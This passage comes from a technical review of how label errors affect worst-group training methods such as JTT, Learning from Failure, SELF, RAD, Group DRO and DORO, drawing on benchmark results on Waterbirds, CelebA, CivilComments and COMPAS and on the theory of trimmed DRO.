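They then checked random samples of 100 flagged and 100 unflagged training examples from each dataset. In FEVER, they found 24 annotation errors among the flagged examples and one among the unflagged. In MultiNLI, they found 10 among the flagged examples and 4 among the unflagged. One FEVER claim gives 1968 as the release year of the song "Nice & Slow". The evidence gives 1998, yet the recorded label is "supports". The first model correctly predicted "refutes", so JTT would have upweighted the mislabeled example.

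JTT still did better than ERM on both datasets, errors included. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | ERM | JTT | JTT without flagged outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 48.6 | 50.5 | 50.2 |
| MultiNLI | 72.0 | 75.5 | 77.3 |

Removing the outliers produced a statistically significant gain of 1.8 points on MultiNLI but made no difference to the worst group on FEVER, even though the flagged examples there contained more errors. Annotation errors may explain some of the gain on MultiNLI, but nine in ten of the flagged examples in the sample had correct labels, so removing them may have helped for other reasons. At these error rates, wrong labels seem to harm JTT only modestly. Chen and colleagues also considered only upweighting factors from 1 to 4, far below the 100 that Liu and colleagues used for Waterbirds, so each wrong label had less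 influence.

### How common label errors are

Error rates differ so much between datasets that no single figure is typical. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022) found that up to 40% of human image labels can be wrong. The 25% label error rate in colored MNIST is deliberate, so it isn't evidence of how common natural errors are.

Labels are often wrong when the task needs expert knowledge. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) describes an expert review of the wildlife photographs in ImageNet-1k, a widely used collection of images in 1,000 classes. The experts judged 12.3% of these photographs to be mislabeled. The rate was 15.5% for classes that name a single species and 9.2% for broader ones. The original annotators were members of the public without special training. The images came from a web search, which relies on photographers' own descriptions, and those can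 also be wrong.

Waterbirds has errors beyond those in CUB. *MaskTune* reports that some landbirds are labeled "waterbird" because of similar species names, and its GitHub page offers a corrected version (*MaskTune* (2022)). A species list in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) still marks the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee as waterbirds. Liu and colleagues' list of waterbirds includes terns but none of these three species. All three names contain the letters "tern", so a text search for "tern" probably caused the mistake.

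CUB has 200 species and about 59 images of each, so the three species make up about 1.5% of the images. That would be about 70 training images, or 6% of those labeled "waterbird". Most of them have water backgrounds, so a model that relies on the background predicts "waterbird", which matches the wrong label, and JTT leaves these images out of its error set. Only the three or four on land are likely to enter it.

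These errors also differ from random flips because they affect whole species, in the test set as well as the training set. A model that learns to label meadowlarks as waterbirds is scored as correct on them, whereas a model that correctly labels all three species as landbirds could reach only about 94% accuracy on either waterbird group. Accuracy on the standard version of Waterbirds is therefore a poor measure of how much these errors harm a method.

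CUB also contains images of birds whose true species is not among its 200 classes. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* describes a corrected version that leaves out 119 such images, about 1% of the total. Relabeling can't fix these outliers for a species classifier, but they may do no harm in Waterbirds, since a bird of the wrong species can still have the right land or water label.

### Whether errors fall more on minorities

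There is little direct evidence on this question. Jo and colleagues call label noise in minority groups an overlooked cause of failure, but they add the errors themselves, so their experiments cannot show where real errors occur. Koh and colleagues warn that CivilComments labels may be noisier for some identities, which is plausible, but they give no measured error rate.

*Bugs in the Data* provides the clearest evidence that error rates can vary widely between classes, with 7% of bird images mislabeled compared with 27% of reptile images. The errors were also systematic, and often involved a common species labeled as a rare one. Giving such an image extra weight would teach the model to call a common animal by a rare one's name. But these differences are between classes, while worst-group training usually targets minorities within a class, such as waterbirds on land.

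In the text datasets, the outliers that Chen and colleagues removed came almost entirely from two classes, supported claims in FEVER and entailed sentences in MultiNLI. In every other group, including the minority groups of the neutral classes, they flagged less than 1% of the error set. So the flags did not generally coincide with the minority groups. But they are only a rough guide to labeling errors, since most of the flagged examples in the samples had correct labels.

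Even if every label is equally likely to be wrong, the errors can do more damage to small groups. Suppose a set of real photographs has the same group sizes as Waterbirds, with 56 waterbirds on land and about 3,500 landbirds on land, and annotators get 1% of the labels wrong at random. About 35 of the landbirds on land are then labeled "waterbird", and they make up about 39% of the images recorded as waterbirds on land. The group recorded as landbirds on land gains about one mislabeled image.

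## Evidence from labels flipped on purpose

Nobody knows exactly which labels in COMPAS or CelebA are wrong, so several teams have added errors at a known rate. They flip a share of the training labels at random, usually 0%, 10%, 20% or 30%, and measure worst-group accuracy on a test set whose labels are left unchanged.

Three studies follow this design closely enough to compare in one table. Oh and colleagues trained whole networks on the flipped labels. In *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) studied last-layer retraining, which refits only the final linear layer of a trained network. Their networks had been trained on unflipped labels, so the noise affected only the refit. Jo and colleagues used flipped labels at every stage of training.

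The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The second column shows whether a method uses group labels for its training examples. The results for ERM, JTT, Learning from Failure and SSA come from Oh and colleagues; those for SELF, RAD, group upweighting and group downsampling come from Stromberg and colleagues; and those for AFR and Group DRO come from Jo and colleagues.

| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | CelebA 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
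|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 68.7 | 64.8 | 64.9 | 62.9 | 48.7 | 47.7 | 48.0 | 48.5 |
| JTT | no | 84.6 | 56.5 | 6.0 | 2.7 | 82.2 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 15.1 |
| Learning from Failure | no | 71.0 | 71.0 | 72.6 | 66.0 | 78.8 | 8.0 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| SELF | no | 92.8 | 7.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 83.5 | 60.5 | 60.0 | 60.7 |
| RAD | no | 91.2 | 79.3 | 50.7 | 19.5 | 83.9 | 81.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AFR | no | 88.3 | 58.7 | 61.2 | 52.9 | 80.9 | 69.4 | 67.7 | 58.8 |
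| SSA | inferred | 88.7 | 87.2 | 80.3 | 74.7 | 89.9 | 73.5 | 67.4 | 63.2 |
| Group upweighting | yes | 91.6 | 90.9 | 88.3 | 84.8 | 86.7 | 84.6 | 82.7 | 82.1 |
| Group downsampling | yes | 92.3 | 89.5 | 86.9 | 78.1 | 85.7 | 84.6 | 84.1 | 83.1 |
| Group DRO | yes | 90.6 | 72.9 | 54.3 | 52.2 | 89.3 | 66.9 | 59.5 | 54.8 |

Label noise barely changes ERM's worst-group accuracy, which was already low and had less room to fall. It still lowers ERM's average accuracy, from 96.9% to 89.3% on Waterbirds and from 95.2% to 85.8% on CelebA.

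Theory predicts more damage to ERM than this. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, analyzed a linear model with enough spare features to memorize any training label. Such a model can learn the true rule and memorize the mislabeled examples, or it can learn the shortcut and memorize whatever the shortcut gets wrong. Suppose that the shortcut agrees with the true label on a share γ of the n training examples, and that a share η of labels are flipped. The true rule leaves nη examples to memorize, and the shortcut leaves n[γη + (1 − γ)(1 − η)]. The shortcut's extra burden is the difference:

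n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η)

On Waterbirds, a model that relies on the shortcut must memorize 240 more images than one that uses the true rule when labels are clean, but only 96 more at 30% noise. Flipped labels therefore shrink the shortcut's disadvantage, and gradient descent tends toward solutions that need less memorization. In Qiao and Low's simulations, noise raised error much more on the minority than on the majority. They found no such clear pattern on real data, and they conjecture that this failure of ERM is less pronounced in practice.

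### Accuracy below chance

At 10% label noise, JTT's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 56.5%, already below ERM's. Its *average* accuracy is 13.5% at 20% noise and 10.7% at 30%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

A model can only be wrong this consistently if it has learned to tell the classes apart. Swapping the JTT model's two answers at 30% noise would raise its average accuracy to 89.3%, the same as ERM's at that noise level. JTT's second model has learned roughly what ERM learned, but with the class names swapped, as happens past the reversal threshold.

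The idealized threshold is a poor predictor of when this happens. Oh and colleagues added JTT's error set to the training data 50 times, which puts the threshold at about 2% noise, but on Waterbirds the reversal came somewhere between 10% and 20%. One likely reason is that the first model fits some of the flipped labels during its 50 passes through the data, which keeps those images out of the error set.

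Oh and colleagues also ran JTT on an artificial problem with two features, 1,000 majority examples and five minority examples. They gave 20% of the examples a random label, which made about 10% of all labels wrong, since half of the random labels are correct by chance. JTT learned a boundary that favored the minority and misclassified the majority. If the same thing happens on Waterbirds, the "worst group" in the table at 20% and 30% noise is one that does well under ordinary training and that JTT harms.

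On CelebA the reversal is less regular. At 20% noise, JTT's worst-group accuracy averages 24.5% with a standard deviation of 36 points. Accuracy cannot go below zero, so such a wide spread means at least one run did far better than the average while others collapsed. Near the threshold, small differences between runs seem to determine which label the model learns.

### Learning from Failure

Learning from Failure (LfF) trains two networks at the same time. One is meant to pick up the shortcut, and the other trains on weighted examples. Ahn and Yun (2022), in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, give the weight as

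W = ℓ_b / (ℓ_b + ℓ_d)

where ℓ_b is the loss of the biased network on an example and ℓ_d is the loss of the second network. Both losses use the recorded label, so a wrong label distorts both.

At 10% label noise, LfF fell from 78.8% to 8.0% on CelebA but hardly changed on Waterbirds. Its weighting formula suggests how both results are possible. If the biased network gives the true class of an easy majority image a probability of 99% and the second network gives it 50%, the image gets a weight of 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.69), or about 0.014, when labeled correctly. When mislabeled, it gets 4.6 / (4.6 + 0.69), or about 0.87. If 10% of such images have flipped labels, the wrong label has almost seven times the total weight of the right one. The second network then moves toward the wrong label, which lowers its loss on the mislabeled images and raises their weight further.

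If the second network has already learned the true class as well as the biased network has, both versions of the image get a weight of 0.5, and the right label outweighs the wrong one by nine to one. LfF can therefore settle into either state, depending on how training starts. This does not explain why it ended up in the bad state on CelebA and the good one on Waterbirds. But LfF was only 2.3 points better than ERM on clean Waterbirds, compared with 30 points on CelebA, so its weights may have had little effect on Waterbirds in the first place.

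Ahn and Yun found the same weakness in LfF, JTT and Disen, a method that weights examples the same way as LfF. They used the published code and settings and changed only the labels, testing JTT on Waterbirds and the other two on a colored version of the MNIST digits. As label noise increased, all three methods began to perform worse than ordinary training. In their plots, the methods' scores for correctly labeled minority examples overlapped with those for mislabeled majority examples.

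Wrong labels do not always harm JTT. *Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2023) reports a test on another colored MNIST, with ten classes and one color per digit. JTT reached 99.3% accuracy, while LfF's training collapsed after a few iterations and ended at 63.9%. The test labels had the same noise as the training labels, so JTT's score implies that fewer than about 1% of them were wrong. At that rate, with errors spread over nine wrong classes, JTT's upweighting factor would have to exceed 1,200 before a wrong label outweighed the right one. LfF does not limit how much more weight a mislabeled image can get than a correctly labeled one. As its biased network becomes certain about a correctly labeled image, that image's weight approaches zero, and a handful of mislabeled images can dominate training.

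### Retraining only the last layer

Two versions of last-layer retraining that don't use group labels do as badly as JTT when labels are flipped, even though flipped labels should do less damage when the network's features stay fixed.

SELF takes the examples in a retraining set that a trained network misclassifies, keeps those with the highest loss, balances the classes, and fine-tunes the last layer on these alone. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy fell from 92.8% to 7.6% at 10% label noise. Jo and colleagues reran it at 20% noise and got 14.7%, compared with 1.4% in the earlier study, so the collapse is not specific to one team's code.

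SELF is more vulnerable to wrong labels than JTT because its final stage contains no ordinary examples to counter them. The retraining set for Waterbirds has 1,199 images, so 10% noise mislabels about 120. Stromberg and colleagues let SELF keep 20, 100 or 500 examples, so at the two smaller sizes, every image it keeps could be mislabeled.

On CelebA, SELF dropped to about 60% at 10% noise and stayed there. The step size of the fine-tuning may explain the difference, though nobody has tested this directly. SELF starts from the original last layer, and very small steps keep it close to that layer whatever the labels. The smallest step size that Stromberg and colleagues tried was 0.000001 on CelebA but 0.0001 on Waterbirds. Waterbirds had the largest minimum of their four datasets and was also the only one on which SELF collapsed completely.

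*Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) proposes RAD, which works more like JTT and needs no group labels. RAD first fits a linear model to the network's features, with a heavy penalty on large coefficients so that the model can use only a few features. These should be the spurious ones, because they are the easiest to exploit. RAD then treats the examples this model gets wrong as the minority and refits the last layer with more weight on them.

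RAD's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 81.8% at 10% noise and exactly 0% at 20% and 30%. This fits the reversal threshold well. The smallest upweighting factor that Stromberg and colleagues tried on CelebA was 5, for which the limit is about 17% noise, so they had a safe setting at 10% noise but not at 20%. The zeros look like something other than a reversal, though, because all ten noise draws gave the same figure. A classifier that gives every image the same label would score 0%, since it gets at least one group entirely wrong. RAD's penalty may remove every feature and leave such a classifier when right and wrong labels nearly cancel out.

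Stromberg and colleagues tried a noise-resistant loss, α-loss, in RAD's first stage, but worst-group accuracy on CelebA still fell from 80.7% at 10% noise to 46.5% at 20%. On colored MNIST, worst-group accuracy at 20% noise was 47.2%, compared with 89.5% for ordinary RAD. RAD selects examples whose labels differ from the first model's predictions, so a first model that resists noise leads it to select mislabeled examples too. The first model found the true minority examples at every noise level, but mislabeled majority examples increasingly outnumbered them.

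### Colored MNIST and CivilComments

Flipped labels did much less damage on two other datasets. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent at the lowest and highest noise levels. The AFR and Group DRO results are again from Jo and colleagues. They measured 16 groups on CivilComments, while Stromberg and colleagues used four, so scores are comparable only within each study.

| Method | Colored MNIST 0% | 30% | CivilComments 0% | 30% |
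|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELF | 92.0 | 90.6 | 60.6 | 60.0 |
| RAD | 93.4 | 88.8 | 81.0 | 54.4 |
| Group upweighting | 95.3 | 92.1 | 80.3 | 79.4 |
| Group downsampling | 95.4 | 93.3 | 79.7 | 81.2 |
| AFR | – | – | 66.2 | 63.3 |
| Group DRO | – | – | 69.0 | 50.1 |

Stromberg and colleagues attribute the colored MNIST results to the ease of the dataset. The digits are simple, the network learned its features from correct labels, and plenty of minority examples remain because a tenth of each class has the unusual color. The tuning probably also helped. On this dataset, the upweighting factors allowed for RAD started at 1, so tuning could turn off the harmful upweighting step.

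The name refers to more than one dataset. The version in Jo and colleagues' comparison has 25% label noise built in and reverses the link between color and label in the test set. ERM's worst-group accuracy there is 3.4%. Stromberg and colleagues must have used a version without that noise, because group accuracies of 95% would be impossible with a quarter of the test labels wrong.

AFR lost only three points on CivilComments but fell from 88.3% to 52.9% on Waterbirds. It trains a network with ERM, then refits the last layer with weights that rise with each example's loss. A validation set determines how steeply they rise. Jo and colleagues explain that steep weights do badly on the validation set when labels are noisy, so validation favors nearly equal weights. AFR then behaves much like ERM with balanced classes. Balancing toxic and non-toxic comments is most of what CivilComments requires,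 but on Waterbirds, balancing the classes doesn't make up for the scarcity of waterbirds on land.

### Would group labels prevent the damage?

If missing group labels caused the damage, methods that have those labels should be safe. The two studies that tested this give opposite answers.

Stromberg and colleagues compared methods that refit the same layer on the same data. One of them, group upweighting, weights each example in inverse proportion to its group's size. At 30% label noise on Waterbirds, group upweighting lost 6.8 points, RAD lost 71.7 and SELF lost 92.2. In this setup, nearly all the damage came from using errors in place of group labels.

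If the group labels are correct, upweighting a whole group raises the weight of its right and wrong class labels by the same factor, so the right ones stay in the majority if fewer than half are wrong. JTT and RAD instead give extra weight only to examples whose labels disagree with the first model.

Jo and colleagues found that Group DRO gave hardly any protection against label noise. At 30% noise, it lost 38.4 points on Waterbirds, slightly more than AFR's 35.4, and 34.5 points on CelebA, where AFR lost 22.1. Group DRO lost 18.9 points on CivilComments.

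The studies differ in where the noise enters. A network trained on flipped labels may learn worse features, and no weighting of the last layer can fully repair them. The best measure of this effect comes from kNN-RAD, a repaired version of RAD that both teams ran. At 30% noise on Waterbirds, it scored 86.9% with features learned from clean labels and 68.9% when the noise affected the whole pipeline. Other differences between the two setups may explain part of that 18-point gap.

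Another difference is that group upweighting fixes its weights in advance, whereas Group DRO, which also uses group labels, keeps shifting weight toward the group with the highest loss. In the Waterbirds training set, 30% noise flips the labels of about 17 of the 56 waterbirds on land. Once a network has learned the right rule, it can lower this group's loss much further only by memorizing those 17 labels, and Group DRO pushes it to do so.

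The data used for the refit matter less than one might expect. Stromberg and colleagues retrained on the Waterbirds validation split, where each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. Its largest group is only 3.5 times the size of its smallest, compared with 62 times in the training set, so there was little imbalance for group upweighting to correct. But the CelebA validation split remains imbalanced, with 47 times as many non-blond women as blond men, and group upweighting lost only 4.6 points there.

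When groups are based on recorded classes, errors in the class labels can also make the group labels wrong. At 30% label noise, about 96% of the training images recorded as waterbirds on land would actually be landbirds, and Group DRO would concentrate on that group.

Results for SSA make Jo and colleagues' result harder to interpret. SSA infers group labels from a small group-labeled set, then runs Group DRO on the inferred groups. Jo and colleagues take Group DRO's decline as a sign that SSA shares its weakness. But in Oh and colleagues' experiments, SSA still reached 74.7% on Waterbirds at 30% noise, 22 points more than Group DRO reached with true group labels in Jo and colleagues' study. Inferred groups are unlikely to be better than true ones, so the gap probably reflects differences in training. Qiao and Low also partly disagree with Jo and colleagues. In their analysis, Group DRO has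 some built-in resistance to label noise, though on real datasets they found no clear advantage over ERM.

The evidence does not include a test of fixed group upweighting on a network that learned everything from noisy labels. Such a test would separate the effect of bad features from the effect of upweighting that depends on the loss. On present evidence, group labels prevent the reversal that makes JTT and SELF fail, but they do not protect a network whose features were learned from wrong labels.

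Even this protection depends on accurate group labels. In their paper on RAD, Stromberg and colleagues studied errors in the second feature, such as the recorded background, while the class labels stayed correct. Suppose that each of two minority groups has a share π of the data, and that a share p of the backgrounds are wrong. Each minority then appears to have a share of

(1 − p)π + p(½ − π)

With π at 2% and p at 10%, the minority's apparent share is 6.6%, so group upweighting gives it less than a third of the weight it should have. Under simplifying assumptions, they proved that the performance of both upweighting and downsampling falls to that of ERM as p approaches one half. In their experiments on several datasets, RAD did better than methods that rely on group labels once 5% of those labels were wrong. A team with unreliable class labels may well have unreliable group labels too.

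### How far the results carry over

The most dramatic figures come partly from settings not adjusted for noise. Oh and colleagues took the baselines' settings from earlier papers, which had chosen them for clean data, and Jo and colleagues did much the same. With an upweighting factor of 1, JTT's second stage is ordinary training. A developer who retuned the factor on a good validation set could therefore avoid falling far below ERM, but would lose what JTT was supposed to add. Stromberg and colleagues did retune at every noise level, and RAD and SELF still collapsed, but the study's search ranges often excluded a harmless setting.

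That tuning relied on a validation set with correct class and group labels, and Jo and colleagues assume one too. In real projects, when training labels are noisy, validation labels often are as well. A full reversal would still be easy to notice. At 20% noise, Oh and colleagues' JTT model would match only about 28% of equally noisy validation labels, while the ERM model would match about 75%. A decline like AFR's or Group DRO's is much harder to see without clean group labels because it mainly affects the worst group.

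The noise is artificial as well. Flipping labels uniformly puts many wrong labels on easy images, where they do the most damage. People more often mislabel images that are hard to classify, and some real errors are systematic, such as the mislabeled species in Waterbirds. Errors confined to minority groups also behave differently from uniform ones.

The main comparisons also leave a gap between 0% and 10% noise, which includes error rates like the 4% in CUB's species labels. The α-loss version of RAD was tested at 5% noise, where its worst-group accuracy was 83.8% on CelebA, slightly better than with clean labels, and 88.0% on colored MNIST, down from 91.7%. Chen and colleagues' results on naturally flawed text also suggest modest harm at low error rates, at least with small upweighting factors. JTT's published factors for images are much larger, so for JTT, more measurements would be most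 useful below 10% noise.

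## Trimming the highest losses inside DRO

One way to keep wrong labels from dominating DRO is to ignore the small share of examples with the highest losses and concentrate on the next hardest. The hope is that mislabeled examples have the highest losses and neglected groups come just below them. Zhai and colleagues built this method into DRO in 2021, starting from a procedure that Shen and Sanghavi had proposed for cleaning data.

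### Iterative trimming

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ with the lowest total loss on all n examples. Trimming also chooses which examples to count:

min over θ and S of the total loss on S, where S contains (1 − ε)n examples

Here ε is the trimming fraction. As *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* explains, this problem is hard to solve exactly even for linear regression, so the procedure alternates between selecting the examples with the lowest loss and training on them. If each round of training finds the best model for its subset, neither step can raise the trimmed loss, but the procedure can still end with a poor subset.

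The procedure also depends on bad examples having a high loss when it trims the highest losses. Shen and Sanghavi trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 40% of the labels wrong. Early in training, the classifiers were more accurate on the correctly labeled images than on the mislabeled ones, whether the errors were random or systematic.

Their main theorem covers linear regression in which some outputs are wrong but the inputs are intact. If enough of the data is clean, and the procedure trims a larger fraction of examples than the fraction with wrong outputs, the distance between its estimate and the true parameters at least halves in every round. The distance stops shrinking at a level set by the ordinary noise in the clean data, and more data does not remove this remaining error.

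Another of their theorems matters more for worst-group training. It covers data that mix several groups, each following its own linear rule. If the procedure starts close enough to one group's rule and trims more than the combined share of the other groups, it converges to that rule and treats the other groups' examples as errors. A model that starts near the majority's rule would therefore learn that rule and trim the minority's examples.

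### DORO's objective

Zhai and colleagues deleted 1,000 COMPAS records in a separate cleaning step, using a simple version of iterative trimming. Their own method, distributional and outlier robust optimization (DORO), trims during training instead. It needs no retraining and deletes nothing permanently, so an example it ignores at one step can count at the next.

DORO assumes that the training data are a mixture, following a model of contamination from the statistician Peter Huber:

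P_train = (1 − ε)P + εP̃

P is the clean distribution, and P̃ is a distribution of outliers that can take any form. The outliers' share ε must be below one half. The goal is a low worst-group risk on P, although the learner sees only P_train. DORO therefore minimizes the lowest DRO risk that any removal of an ε share can produce:

DORO risk = min over P′ of the DRO risk on P′, subject to P_train = (1 − ε)P′ + εP̃′ for some P̃′

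For CVaR and χ²-DRO, removing the examples with the highest losses lowers the risk most. With 10,000 examples, ε = 1% and α = 5%, the CVaR version ignores the 100 highest losses and averages the next 495, which are 5% of the remaining 9,900.

Trimming can correct the ranking in the earlier example, where 1,000 of 10,000 labels were wrong and CVaR ranked a useless model above an accurate one. With ε = 10%, trimming removes all the flipped examples, and the accurate model's score falls from 4.6 to 0.01 while the useless model's stays at 0.69. Trimming only 9% leaves 100 flipped examples in a tail of 455, and the accurate model scores 1.02, still worse than the useless one. Zhai and colleagues say that ε should not be below the real noise level, but the user has to guess that level.

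### One step of the algorithm

Deep networks train on small random batches, so DORO trims each batch separately:

1. Draw a batch of n training examples and compute their losses.
2. Sort the losses and drop the εn highest, rounding εn down to a whole number.
3. On the remaining examples, find the threshold t that minimizes the dual formula for CVaR or χ²-DRO.
4. Keep t fixed and take one gradient step to lower the result.

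DORO dropped very few examples per batch on CelebA and CivilComments. In the best CVaR run on CelebA, ε was 0.5% and each batch had 400 images, so DORO dropped two and trained on the worst fifth of the rest, about 80 images. On CivilComments, with ε = 1% and batches of 128, it dropped one comment. On COMPAS, where the best ε was 20%, it dropped 25 of every 128 records.

Trimming each batch only approximates trimming the whole dataset. Suppose that 0.5% of CelebA is noise, as Zhai and colleagues guess, and that DORO drops two images from each batch of 400. A batch then contains two noisy images on average, but about a third of batches contain three or more, so at least one stays in. About 40% contain fewer than two, and DORO drops at least one valid image from each of those.

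### The guarantees

Zhai and colleagues proved two upper bounds for DORO. One compares the model with the lowest DORO risk, θ̂, with the best possible model on clean data. It assumes that losses are not too extreme on clean data, in the sense that the average of ℓ²ᵏ is at most σ₂ₖ²ᵏ for some whole number k. A larger k is a stricter assumption. With all risks measured on the clean distribution P, the bounds are:

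CVaR of θ̂ − lowest possible CVaR ≤ C · σ₂ₖ · ε^(1 − 1/(2k))

χ²-DRO risk of θ̂ − lowest possible χ²-DRO risk ≤ C′ · σ₂ₖ · ε^(1/2 − 1/(2k)), for k > 1

C depends on α and k, and C′ depends on k and the limit on reweighting. With ε = 1% and k = 2, the factor involving ε is about 0.03 for CVaR and 0.32 for χ²-DRO. The weaker bound for χ²-DRO is consistent with its greater sensitivity to extreme losses.

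They also proved matching lower bounds, so no method that uses only the contaminated data can improve on these rates by more than a constant factor. The proof builds a case in which the same data have two explanations. In a numerical example with α = 5% and ε = 1%, model A has a loss of 0 on 9,900 of 10,000 examples and 10 on the other 100, while model B has a loss of 1 on every example.

- If the 100 examples are valid, A's CVaR is 2, because the tail of 500 contains 100 losses of 10. B's CVaR is 1, so B is better.
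- If the 100 examples are outliers, A's CVaR on the clean data is 0. B's is still 1, so A is better.

The training data are identical in both cases, so any method that picks one of these models is off by 1 in one of the cases. DORO drops the 100 hard examples and picks A, which is the wrong choice if those examples are a real minority. Doing better would require knowing more about what clean data look like.

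The other upper bound concerns the worst group directly. For any model,

worst-group risk on P ≤ max{ 3 · DORO risk on P_train, (3σ/α) · √(ε/(1 − ε)) }

where σ² is a limit on the average squared loss over clean data. The first term is useful, since a low DORO risk then guarantees a low worst-group risk, up to a factor of three. But training cannot reduce the second term. With α = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and σ = 1, it is about 6.0. A model that gives both classes a probability of 50% has a loss of only 0.69, and a loss of 6.0 corresponds to giving the correct label a probability of about 0.24%. The bound therefore says almost nothing about a typical classifier. To bring the second term below 0.69 with the same α and σ, no more than about one example in 7,500 could be an outlier.

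A smaller σ does not solve the problem. If the worst group has an average loss of R and at least a share α of the data, the average squared loss over all the data is at least αR². Putting this into the second term gives at least

3R · √(ε/(α(1 − ε)))

This is more than R unless ε is below roughly α/9, which is about 0.55% for a group with 5% of the data. At higher values of ε, the theorem only bounds the group's loss by a number larger than the loss itself, which would be true of any training method. Evidence that DORO works in practice therefore has to come from experiments.

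### Benchmark results

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent from Zhai and colleagues' 2021 experiments, with 95% confidence intervals. They ran each method ten times on COMPAS and CelebA and five times on CivilComments.

| Dataset | ERM | CVaR-DORO | χ²-DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 ± 0.2 | 69.1 ± 0.1 | 69.2 ± 0.1 |
| CelebA | 53.9 ± 2.0 | 72.2 ± 3.1 | 68.3 ± 1.8 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 ± 2.5 | 68.0 ± 2.1 | 67.2 ± 2.5 |

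Both versions of DORO did better than ERM on all three datasets, though by less than half a point on COMPAS. On CivilComments, the intervals overlap.

Trimming also raised every worst-group score compared with DRO alone. CVaR gained 0.9 points on COMPAS, 5.7 on CelebA and 4.1 on CivilComments, while χ²-DRO gained 1.9, 0.6 and 1.6. Both gains on COMPAS exceed the uncertainty, CVaR's gain on CelebA barely exceeds it, and the other three are within it. DORO also had an extra setting to tune, ε, which gives it a small advantage in a comparison of best results.

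Zhai and colleagues' claim that DORO also consistently improves average accuracy holds for CVaR-DORO but not for χ²-DORO. On CelebA, CVaR-DORO's average accuracy was 92.9%, about 10 points higher than CVaR's, while χ²-DORO's was 82.2%, slightly below the 83.9% of χ²-DRO.

Trimming also made average accuracy steadier during training. With ε = 1% on CelebA, its standard deviation between epochs fell from 11.5 to 4.0 points for CVaR and from 8.9 to 1.6 for χ²-DRO. Worst-group accuracy still varied much more, with standard deviations of 16.8 points for CVaR-DORO and 13.0 for χ²-DORO, compared with 8.6 for ERM.

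It is less clear that DORO works by removing errors. On COMPAS, trimming a fifth of each batch removes so many hard-to-predict records that, by the earlier calculation, DRO could work even if every record is correct. On CelebA, CVaR with α = 0.2 reached 49.9% worst-group accuracy, and trimming 0.5% of each batch at the same α raised it to 72.2%. If 0.5% of the images are noise, they make up at most 2.5% of the fifth of images with the highest losses, so removing noise alone does not seem enough to explain a gain of 22 points.

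### Choosing a model without group labels

For all these results, Zhai and colleagues used group labels in the validation set to choose α, ε and the best epoch. The next table compares this with three ways of choosing the epoch without group labels. It gives worst-group accuracy on CelebA in percent, with α = 0.2 and ε = 0.5% for both versions of DORO.

| The chosen epoch has the | ERM | CVaR-DORO | χ²-DORO |
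|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-group accuracy (needs group labels) | 53.9 | 72.2 | 65.4 |
| Highest average accuracy | 45.8 | 45.4 | 22.1 |
| Lowest CVaR | 44.8 | 39.8 | 29.8 |
| Lowest CVaR-DORO risk | 44.5 | 41.3 | 23.6 |

Without group labels, CVaR-DORO lost its whole advantage and χ²-DORO fell far below ERM. Even choosing the epoch with the lowest CVaR-DORO risk, the quantity CVaR-DORO minimizes, gave a worse model than ERM. The CVaR-DORO runs still benefited somewhat from group labels, which were used to choose α and ε.

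Zhai and colleagues explain that CVaR is only an upper bound on worst-group risk, so the model with the lowest CVaR may not have the lowest worst-group risk. Using Hu and colleagues' theorem on 0-1 loss, they also argue that no selection rule can be provably better than average accuracy without some assumption about the groups, because for any rule there are possible groups for which it does no better.

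In 2022, Zeng and colleagues tested CVaR-DORO without group labels, choosing every setting by overall performance on the validation set. Their tests included a contaminated version of Waterbirds, in which they flipped 2% of the labels and distorted another 3% of the images by blurring them, changing their colors or reducing the number of color levels. They contaminated both the training and the validation data. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. Group DRO used the true group labels.

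| Dataset | ERM | CVaR-DORO | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 47.1 | 47.1 | 46.3 |
| Waterbirds, clean | 60.8 | 58.9 | 86.7 |
| Waterbirds, contaminated | 52.5 | 66.4 | 85.5 |
| CivilComments | 46.6 | 49.1 | 69.4 |
| Artificial data, clean | 66.7 | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Artificial data, 5% of labels flipped | 53.3 | 60.0 | 80.0 |

The COMPAS scores are lower than in Zhai and colleagues' experiments because Zeng and colleagues used 12 smaller groups that combine race, sex and outcome. DORO did not improve the score on COMPAS and slightly lowered it on clean Waterbirds, but it beat ERM by 14 points on contaminated Waterbirds. That result is the best evidence that DORO can help without group labels when the data contain known outliers.

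That gain may be unreliable, because DORO scored 7.5 points higher on contaminated Waterbirds than on clean Waterbirds, and adding errors should not improve a method. Some of the difference probably comes from chance or from the settings that validation favored, and the scores have no confidence intervals. On the artificial data, every score is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests that the worst group had only 15 test examples and that DORO's gain there came from classifying one more of them correctly.

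The CivilComments result may not involve any trimming. Zeng and colleagues used batches of 32 comments and tried ε values of 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 20%. The published algorithm rounds down the number of examples to drop, so the three smallest values drop nothing and leave plain CVaR. An ε of 10% drops three comments, or 9% of the batch, so Zeng and colleagues never tested trimming in the range that had worked best in Zhai and colleagues' experiments.

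As an extension, Zeng and colleagues suggest training with DORO and then choosing among the models using groups that software infers in the validation data. This might help with selection, but only if the inferred groups are close enough to the real ones.

### The 2025 critique

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, agree with DORO's framing, which treats errors in the training data and changes between training and test data as separate problems. They object to its algorithm and theory.

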